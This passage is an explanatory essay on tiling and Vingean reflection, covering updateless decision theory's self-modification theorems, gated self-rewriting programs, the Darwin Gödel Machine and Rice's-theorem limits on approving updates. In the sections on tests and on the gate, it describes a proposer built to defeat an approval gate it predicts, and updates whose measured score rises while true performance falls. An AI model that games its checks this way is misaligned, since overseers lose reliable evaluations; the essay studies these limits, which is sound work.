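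Wei Dai soon found a fault in this first version, now called UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows which try it is on, so the two tries count as different observations and it chooses a response to each separately. If it gives probability q to pressing green on the other try, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above one third. An agent whose prior makes red likely enough will press red twice and earn $5 instead of $10.

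UDT 1.1 corrects this by choosing a response to every possible observation in one step. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It picks the mapping with the highest expected utility, then looks up its response to each input it receives.

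### What counts as rewriting oneself

Demski and colleagues observe that nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT, although much of UDT's appeal was that it avoided the need for commitments. Their 2025 paper gives several such theorems, which they call mathematical sketches.

In this setting, an agent's observation includes its memory, so a policy covers everything the agent could remember as well as everything it could see. Some actions are self-modifying. Such an action, m, forces the agent to respond in a particular way to one or more other observations. For each m there is an ordinary action, m₀, that looks identical from outside. If m is a robot rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, m₀ is the robot going through the same motions without changing anything. A policy's effective behaviour is what an outside observer would see once all its modifications had taken effect.

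A UDT 1.1 agent provably never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if any two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. This is because for every policy that includes a rewrite, there is one without rewrites that produces the same behaviour and therefore has the same expected utility.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust or distrust. A UDT 1.0 agent faces something closer to the problem of Vingean reflection because it chooses each response separately, while unsure how it will choose the others.

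### Five assumptions

The main theorem is about UDT 1.0 and depends on the difference between naming an action and describing it. An agent can know that it will take the route described as "whichever route has the highest expected utility" without knowing that the route is the one named "the loading bay".

Two descriptions matter for the proof. Let o be the present observation and o′ the one whose response a rewrite would change. Write E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ b) for the expected utility if the agent responds to o with a and to o′ with b. BEST is the response b to o′ for which E(o′ ↦ b) is highest, whichever that is. JOINT is the second half of the pair (a, b) for which E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ b) is highest, whichever that is. In what follows, a is always an ordinary action. The assumptions are these:

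1. Limited Self-Modification. Each self-modifying action m changes the response to exactly one other observation, o′, and the response b that it forces is not itself a rewrite.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness. E(o ↦ m) = E(o ↦ m₀, o′ ↦ b). Forcing a later response by a rewrite is worth the same as going through the motions now and then giving that response anyway.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax. max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ JOINT) ≥ max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ b), where the left side takes the best a and the right side takes the best pair. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option at which a quantity is highest.) The agent expects at least as much from the description "the second half of the best pair" as from the best pair it could name.
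4. Action Coordination. P(BEST = JOINT) = 1. The agent is certain that the best response to o′ taken alone is also the second half of the best pair.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure. P(π(o′) = BEST) = 1. The agent is certain that it will choose its response to o′ by the UDT 1.0 rule.

By the theorem, these assumptions imply that E(o ↦ m) ≤ max E(o ↦ a) for every self-modifying action m, so no rewrite has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action.

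### The chain of inequalities

A small example has one decision in the evening and one the next morning. In the evening (o), the warehouse robot can charge its battery fully or stop at half. In the morning (o′), it finds the corridor blocked and can take the loading bay or the slow route. Its prior gives the four combinations these values:

| | Loading bay in the morning | Slow route in the morning |
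|---|---|---|
| Full charge in the evening | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Half charge in the evening | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The robot's suggester proposes a rewrite, m, in which the robot charges fully and also alters its code so that it takes the slow route in the morning. The ordinary action m₀ is to charge fully and leave the code unchanged. The proof goes in six steps from the value of the rewrite to the value of the best ordinary action.

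| Step | Value in the example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E(o ↦ m) = E(o ↦ m₀, o′ ↦ b) | 0.60 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ b), best a for this b | 0.60 | m₀ is one of the ordinary actions |
| ≤ max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ b), best pair | 0.80 | b is one of the possible responses |
| ≤ max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ JOINT) | 0.80 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = max E(o ↦ a, o′ ↦ BEST) | 0.80 | Action Coordination |
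| = max E(o ↦ a) | 0.80 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So the rewrite is worth 0.60, and charging fully without a rewrite is worth 0.80. A different rewrite, which fixes the morning response as the loading bay, is also worth 0.80. The theorem rules out a strict preference for rewriting but allows ties, so the robot might still choose this second rewrite unless its designers add a tie-breaking rule.

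Demski and colleagues count the theorem as Vingean because the last three steps of its proof refer to the morning's action only by description. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the robot infer "my later action will be good" from "my later action will come from the right procedure", roughly as the soundness schema did in the proof-based argument. As Armstrong observed, Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities, so the assumption does not lead to the same contradiction. But the theorem assumes Faith in Joint Argmax and does not derive it from how the robot reasons.

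Action Coordination excludes the coloured buttons. Pressing green both times is best there, but an agent that expects to press red on one try does best to press red on the other. Such an agent would gain by forcing its other response to be green, so a theorem that covered this case would be false.

Limited Self-Modification is also a severe assumption, since a new route planner would change the robot's response to almost everything. Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can relax it, but doubt that it can be dropped entirely for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. Their formalism also assumes that a rewrite is certain to work. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports that a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special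 class of self-modifying actions and instead has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

### Knowing the value of a choice not yet made

Suppose that in the evening the robot has not worked through the morning's calculation. It has the four values in the table, but gives a 10% chance that the calculation will come out in favour of the slow route. If it charges fully and then takes the action described as JOINT, it expects

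0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78.

Faith in Joint Argmax requires at least 0.80, so the assumption fails. The rewrite that fixes the loading bay is still worth 0.80, and the robot now strictly prefers it to leaving the decision open.

To be sure of avoiding this, the robot would have to know in advance how its later calculations will come out, or at least how good the results will be. That is very close to the logical omniscience that Vingean reflection was supposed to do without. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They add that an agent that overestimates the value of its later choice also satisfies the assumption, so an agent can keep its decision rule just because it is overconfident.

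The theorem also shares a limitation with the usual expected-utility model. Every expectation in the chain uses the same prior, so the morning robot may have seen more than the evening robot, but it does not reason any better.

Logical induction describes agents whose estimates improve with thought, but it is hard to combine with UDT. An inductor's early estimates can be almost anything, since it has had no time to compute. A UDT agent that followed its earliest beliefs would be permanently committed to nearly arbitrary judgements.

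Demski and colleagues use a variant of Omega's game to describe what the agent should do instead. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. In one version, when the coin lands heads, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses the evidence and refuses to pay only if the chance of tails is above 100/101. It would take 100 practice tails in a row to raise the chance that high. In another version, Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice. UDT 1.1 then pays even after a thousand tails, just as it would with a fair coin.

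So the agent behaves as if it had updated, except where another party's response depends on what it would have done with different evidence. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they do not yet know how to achieve this. One difficulty is that the agent's "observation" would have to be its entire state of belief, and a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability to.

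### When the world cares how you decide

Fairness assumptions are older than this theorem. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent following an optimal policy will not modify itself, and so will not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes explicit the premise that an agent's beliefs and utilities may depend on what it does in the world but not on how it modifies itself. For beliefs, the paper calls this mainly a technical assumption. It argues that designers then don't need to penalise self-modification, and that a penalty could discourage useful changes as well as dangerous ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption about agents that are not perfectly rational and can switch to any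 policy.

Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because a world could punish agents for keeping their decision rule. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, which it can avoid doing, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python.

But fairness also fails in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the robot's morning calculation uses battery power worth 0.01, and a stored answer uses none. Choosing the loading bay in advance is then worth 0.80, and calculating the answer in the morning is worth 0.79. The robot behaves identically in both cases, yet it prefers the rewrite. This preference is harmless, but it shows how much the assumption leaves out, since reaching the same decisions faster or with fewer resources is one of the main reasons an agent would have to rewrite itself.

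Fairness can also fail because an early decision and a late one are evidence of different things. Suppose our firm and another share a gate, and tomorrow their robots will arrive at it together. Each can yield or push through. If both yield, our robot gets 0.80, and if both push, it gets 0.30. If only one yields, the one that pushes gets 1 and the other gets 0. Tonight the two robots run the same program, so there is a 95% probability that the other robot will make the same decision tonight as ours. Overnight each will learn from different traffic, so tomorrow neither robot's decision will be evidence about the other's. The other robot will then be as likely to push as to yield.

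A rewrite tonight that makes our robot yield is worth 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Leaving its code alone and yielding tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values to be equal. The best plan that leaves the code alone is to push tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. This is less than 0.76, so the robot rewrites itself.

This case is harder to dismiss than a punishment for using C++, because an agent that becomes much more capable will probably resemble different agents than it does now. A defender of UDT can reply that such theorems are checks on how a theory behaves in easy conditions, and that outside those conditions the agent need only choose a sensible successor. A robot that commits to yielding has arguably done so.

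### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 working note with no named author and no sign of peer review, tries to remove the demand for omniscience. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by a small amount, ε. In the chain of inequalities that assumption appears only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so the error passes through without growing:

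E(o ↦ m) ≤ max E(o ↦ a) + ε.

In the robot's case, ε is 0.02, exactly the amount by which it preferred to fix the loading bay. This part of the note is easy to check and looks right.

The note then supposes that the agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and learns what each combination of actions is worth. Using a theory of learning for agents with limited computing power that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023, it argues that the error, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero. The other steps in the chain also have errors when the agent is not omniscient, and the note argues that their averages shrink to zero too.

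The robot's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. If it misjudged its later choice by 0.2 on nights 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 such errors in 10,000 nights, for an average of only 0.002 per night. This hardly matters for most decisions, but a single error could lead the robot to install a rewrite that may be permanent.

Replacing omniscience also requires new assumptions. The main version requires that one evening action be better than the others whatever the robot does in the morning, and that the robot's evening choice carry no information about its morning choice. The note gives an example in which the second condition fails. Suppose a full charge is worth 0.9 with the loading bay and 0.2 with the slow route, while a half charge is worth 0.8 with the loading bay and 0.1 with the slow route. A full charge is better either way. But if the robot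 believes it will take the slow route after a full charge and the loading bay after a half charge, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and chooses the half charge.

The note offers two ways to drop that condition. In the first, the agent checks for itself whether the action it actually takes is the best one whatever its other response is. Its trust then extends only to situations that pass the check, and the best policy may not be among them. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because the fairness assumption implies that each rewrite is worth the same as some combination of ordinary actions. The robot would still have to ram the shelves again and again, because that is an ordinary action. This version also assumes that each combination's average value stays the same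 over time.

All versions keep the fairness assumption and the limit of one changed response per rewrite. They also assume that the successor still uses its predecessor's system of probabilities. A more capable successor would presumably have its own system, a case the note lists as an open question.

### Why Demski left the proof-based approach

Demski has said that he is no longer interested in the approach built around Löb's theorem. Probabilistic tiling results seem strong enough to him, and their solutions seem less suspicious. He also thinks agents are better described as maximising expected value than as acting only on proofs. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than certify each action with a proof. He would then show that those properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions available, and examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He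 still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though perhaps through a related result, Payor's Lemma.

According to *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research-training programme MATS, a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Nobody can prove safety without assumptions, so researchers have to keep track of the ones they use. By that standard, the 2025 theorem is useful partly because its assumptions are so explicit. The proof-based approach also relies on many assumptions, but it never required an agent to know how good its future choices would be.

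His case for UDT starts from tiling. He considers a decision theory inconsistent in some sense if it recommends switching to a different one, and most existing candidates fail this test. He also argues for judging a decision theory like a design, by putting it into a problem and seeing how well the agent does overall. An agent consists of many decisions with a shared purpose, and on this view something has gone wrong if they work against one another.

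### Objections to updateless choice

Many philosophers do not accept faring well as the test of rationality. Schwarz argues against it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is about a close relative of UDT. In one case, an agent faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Whatever the agent sees in the boxes, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking just the second, so Schwarz holds that taking both is rational. On his view, people who take one box mostly leave with a million because the predictor rewards them for being irrational. Likewise, the updating agent that wants to become a payer before Omega's toss has found out that Omega rewards payers, not that paying on tails is rational.

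*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the recommendations but justifies them differently. It suggests treating them as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory, and predicts that people who find UDT absurd will find this easier to accept. The difference matters little to a designer, since the agent would pay Omega under either account.

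Intuitions about whether to pay Omega depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers in everyday life. Someone who expects to meet Omega only once, and has just seen tails, may say that they care about the world they are in, not one where the coin landed heads.

That reply is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that cares about both outcomes nets $9,900 every time, while an agent that cares only about the actual one sees no benefit in paying, refuses, and gets nothing. The second agent does worse in every world, including the one it cares about, though this does not prove that its values are incoherent.

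A harder problem for UDT is where the prior comes from. An updating agent needs only its present beliefs, but a UDT agent also needs a prior by which to judge all its policies, and Demski counts this as a real drawback. For example, a second predictor might give $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent will meet one of the two predictors, and gives probability r to its being the second, then a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − r) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000. Paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. A UDT agent that meets Omega and sees tails still has to decide by the r it started with, even though it now knows which predictor it met.

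## Programs that rewrite themselves, and whether the obstacle matters for them

Programs that edit their own code already exist, and each needs a way to decide which edits take effect. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can judge every possible edit correctly. Developers can instead use a fixed checker that requires a proof for every edit, or test each edited version and keep the ones that do well.

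### A checker that stays fixed

A program is reflective if it can inspect and modify itself. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers built several reflective programming languages, in which a running program could change the rules the computer used to interpret it. These languages were very hard to reason about. For example, if a program can inspect its own text, you can't safely replace "1 + 1" with "2", because another part of the program might read that text and behave differently.

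Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that proof checkers and language models now make such systems manageable. Her design has three parts. The substrate is the system that changes, such as a programming language's interpreter. The proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. The proposer and the gate correspond to the suggester and the verifier, except that they always handle changes to the system itself.

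Amin's main example is an interpreter for a language in which (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) ordinarily makes no sense, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change treats a number in that position as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a proof that the change is a conservative extension, which means roughly that everything that already worked still gives the same result. Lean, a proof-checking program, checks the proof. Since (+ 1 2) is still 3, the proof succeeds and the gate admits the change. Another proposal would double every numerical result. That would turn (+ 1 2) into 6, so no valid proof exists, and the gate rejects it.

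Each change the gate accepts preserves the results of the version before it, so the original expressions keep their original results however many changes are made. This argument assumes that Lean's logic is sound, but only the people who set up the system have to believe that, as with the operating system whose updates can't change its proof checker. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the same gate checks each later proof when it arrives, and no version has to vouch for proofs it hasn't seen.

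The drawback is that the system can't improve the gate itself. It can't install a faster proof checker, adopt a new axiom or relax the standard for admission. That standard can also exclude useful changes. If the original interpreter got some sum wrong, a correction would change an existing result, so a gate that allowed only conservative extensions would reject it.

Amin also describes a tower of gates, in which the system can change a gate's standard, but only through the gate one level up. This gives more freedom, but it can bring the obstacle back. Suppose the lower gate admits changes with proofs in a theory T, and someone proposes that it also accept proofs that use a new axiom. Approving this change at the upper gate requires a reason to believe that whatever the new axiom helps to prove will be true. A stronger theory could provide one, as on the ladder of theories, but then the topmost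 gate still has to stay fixed. Amin leaves the logic of such repeated reflection open.

A fixed checker is also useful for a system that never rewrites itself. In *VerAct*, Nguyen has a language model propose actions and a separate symbolic program check them against safety rules, such as limits on medication or spending. Suppose a patient may take at most 4,000 mg of a drug in any 24 hours and took 1,000 mg at 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm. Another 1,000 mg at 7 the next morning would break the rule, but the same dose at 9 would not, because the 8 am dose would no longer count. Checking this requires working out which doses fall within the period and adding them up, and language models are unreliable at both. When Nguyen had them verify their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time and errors in arithmetic.

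Over 28,080 trial runs with four language models, VerAct completed 80.1% of its tasks and broke no rules. An alternative in which models wrote code to act as a safeguard completed only 15.4%. The success rate is more surprising than the absence of violations, since a correct checker stops every violation of the rules it contains, and a system that refused to do anything would have the same safety record. The result suggests that strict checking can leave an agent able to do most of its work, at least where people can write the rules down exactly. Nobody has yet written such a rule for deciding whether a new program is a better agent than the old one.

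### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but replaces the proof with a test. It consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions for working on code. The machine rewrites this program but leaves the language model unchanged.

The machine keeps an archive of versions of itself. In each round it picks a version, favouring those that score well. That version looks at tasks it failed and edits its own code. The machine then runs the edited version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Versions with mediocre scores stay in the archive too, because one of them may have better descendants. The machine's developers reported that the best version solved 50% of the problems they used from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source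 software, compared with 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These are large gains, but the benchmark was later found to be faulty. The developers drew their problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in that version, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Prior exposure can't easily explain the whole improvement, since the first and last versions of the agent used the same language model. But faulty tests give no credit for some good edits, and they may reward an edit that only makes the agent better at guessing what the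 tests check for.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on outside benchmarks and standards. The evidence they review suggests this is because language models that revise their answers without outside feedback often make them worse, and the gains from repeated self-criticism tend to stop after a few rounds. They also describe a later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how well a version's line of descendants will perform. This comes closer to the question in Vingean reflection, but the estimate is statistical and gives no guarantee about any particular descendant.

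Tests can mislead even if each one is accurate and nobody is trying to cheat. The chain of updates in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, in which the measured score rises while the true score falls, uses a simple trick. There is a set of tasks with a time limit for each. Every new version makes one slow but correct answer fast and gives up on another task altogether. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

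| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three updates pass the test, although version 3 solves only half as many tasks as the original. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the program adapted to the schedule of these checks.

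AI companies also rely on tests and human judgement when they use AI to build its successors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, a figure based on ratings by its own models. In its June 2026 system card, the safety document for two of its new models, Anthropic stated that one of them could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Because that judgement rests on evidence, people can dispute it in a way that they can't dispute a valid proof.

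### No procedure can judge every rewrite

No procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether the second is better. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program has it. Such a property is called undecidable. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, which are easy to check.

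The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose the property is "outputs 1 when given the input 0". For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, outputs 1. The new program has the property exactly when M stops. A procedure that could determine whether any given program has the property could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour, with another behaviour in place of "outputs 1".

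*The Self-Improvement Problem* applies this kind of reasoning to a gate that approves updates. In its simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and otherwise scores 0. The gate must always reach a decision, must never approve an update that isn't an improvement and must never reject one that is. Suppose the current program scores 0, and someone proposes a replacement that works as follows:

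1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current program with itself.
2. If the gate approves, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. If the gate approves the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. So every gate gets at least one case wrong.

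The paper acknowledges that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The construction also shows what a proposer could do if it had learned to predict the gate. It extends to an apparently easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, rather than judge every candidate. The gate may even read the code that generates the list. It still fails when the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the others are copies of the current program.

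Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every case, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer, which would always be correct. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad proposal harder to construct, but the proposal still exists.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the gate must handle every possible program and that candidates can run indefinitely. If candidates have a time limit, one that tries to run the gate inside itself can't finish, because the gate takes longer than that limit to evaluate its candidates. The theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a computable procedure.

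The gate can also accept only updates with valid proofs in a sound theory. It then never approves a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. This is because a program could list every provable update by working through all possible proofs in order, but no program can list every true improvement. To do so, it would have to recognise all the programs that score 0, including those that run forever without giving an answer.

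### How this differs from the Löbian obstacle

Undecidability means that no one method works for all programs. It never applies to a single program, because either "safe" or "unsafe" is the right answer, and a procedure that always gives that answer would be correct. The difficulty is knowing which procedure that is. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, can stop a parent from approving one particular successor, such as the warehouse robot's old program with a slightly faster search.

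Avoiding one limit therefore doesn't remove the other. An agent could avoid undecidability by considering only successors from a class of programs that are easy to analyse. But if those successors act on proofs the parent hasn't seen, the parent still needs the soundness schema. A parent with a stronger theory can approve the successor, but Rice's theorem still applies to that parent.

### The claim that general AI can't be verifiably safe

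*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, makes a much stronger claim. It describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next, and proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether applying the rule once leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The theorem requires that the rule make at least one safe program unsafe, and that its effect depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. A program that never answers must also count as unsafe and stay unsafe. Under these conditions, whether a program keeps its safety status depends only on its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

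This theorem looks correct, but the preprint wrongly infers from it that a procedure can certify a system as permanently safe only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour, and concludes that no AI can be both general and verifiably safe. A small example shows the error in the inference.

Suppose a program is safe if it outputs an even whole number for every input. The rewriting rule adds 2 to each output, except that it changes 0 to 1. A program that always outputs 0 is safe, and the rule makes it unsafe, so the theorem's conditions hold. If the starting program always outputs 2 instead, its successors output 4, 6, 8 and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but a two-line proof shows that every version is safe. We can therefore certify this program even though no procedure works for every starting program.

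Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any checker that finishes in finite time can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so the system could always misbehave in the part it didn't examine. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads code, because one proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

By the preprint's own account, the theorem need not apply if the designers permit only certain kinds of self-modification, as a gate like Amin's does. The preprint describes such a system as less than fully general, so its conclusion depends largely on how one defines "general". It also states that whether a particular system will become unsafe is an empirical question. The theorem is a good reason to restrict what a self-modifying system may do, but it does not show that a capable system with such restrictions must be unverifiable.

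### Would a capable agent run into the obstacle?

None of the working systems described so far has to overcome the Löbian obstacle. People and fixed software decide which changes to adopt, so no program has to justify a successor by trusting its own proof system. Whether the obstacle matters therefore depends on if future agents will have to make such decisions themselves, and on how they will reason about them.

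Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on verification and machine learning, argued about this in the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's research. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine an exact emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which ones are safe. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up with different values or give up on most of the changes, because ordinary reasoning could not make it confident enough that they were safe.

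If each change had one chance in a million of doing permanent damage, a billion changes would do damage about 1,000 times on average. To keep the total risk below 1%, each change could carry a risk of at most about one in 100 billion. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that might give a person that much confidence.

This argument is strongest if mistakes are permanent and nobody notices them. If the emulation can detect a bad change and restore an earlier version, it can tolerate a much higher rate of error. Proof also removes just part of the risk, because a theorem about a successor is only as reliable as the model behind it. But if a mistake changes an agent's values, the agent may not want to undo it, because it will judge the change by its new values.

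Steinhardt replied that researchers who analyse programs routinely prove facts about them, despite general undecidability results. An agent can also choose modifications that are easy to verify. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and working out which groups could follow which. For the warehouse robot, the groups might be "battery high", "battery low" and "battery empty". Suppose the new program always sends the robot to the charger when the battery is low, and the analysis finds no way to get from "low" to "empty". The battery then never runs out, however complicated the route planner is. The analysis may include transitions that never happen in practice, as long as it includes every transition that could happen.

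Fallenstein agreed that useful classes of programs can be verified, but said this was a different problem. Suppose a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The first AI can't analyse the millionth in detail, because a far more intelligent system will have designed it on principles the first doesn't know. The first AI has to argue that each AI builds only safe successors because a safe AI built it, and this requires trusting the reasoning of later AIs. Steinhardt's method can show that the robot's battery never runs out, but it doesn't obviously extend to programs that nobody has designed yet.

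This seems to me a good answer to the argument from program analysis, though it leaves Steinhardt's other objection.

Humans predict their own behaviour reasonably well without formal proofs, and one skeptic saw no reason why an AI should be different. He wanted concrete examples of systems that would run into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models of agents that reason by logic, explaining that nobody could yet write down a self-rewriting general AI of any kind.

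Christiano, whose work on probabilities had started the argument, took a position between them. He accepted that people somehow manage this kind of reasoning, and that an agent could form justified beliefs about itself without proving anything. But nobody had a formal framework for the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". On this view, the obstacle shows a gap in our understanding of reasoning, even if it never stops a machine.

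Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, later assessed the part of MIRI's research that includes Vingean reflection. He agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory and that basic science has often paid off in unexpected ways. But he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI strongly supported the work, and he thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do. He estimated about a 20% chance that the research would help significantly if it matured and little other safety research took place, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. He also expected parts of his assessment to turn out wrong.

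Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the research came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of his day. The systems that now write most of Anthropic's code are still trained neural networks, so by his reasoning the research is less likely to apply directly. But his estimates covered several topics together, so they don't include a separate figure for Vingean reflection.

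Supporters of the research reply that moving away from formal proof doesn't remove the paradoxes. Steinhardt accepted that many of the logical obstacles carry over to less formal reasoning. A clear example is the agents that put off pressing a button while 99% sure that a later version would press it. That result shows that replacing proof with probability doesn't by itself make it safe to trust a successor. It is weaker evidence about trained systems, because the agents in the theorem have an endless future, share exactly the same probabilities and don't care how late the task gets done.
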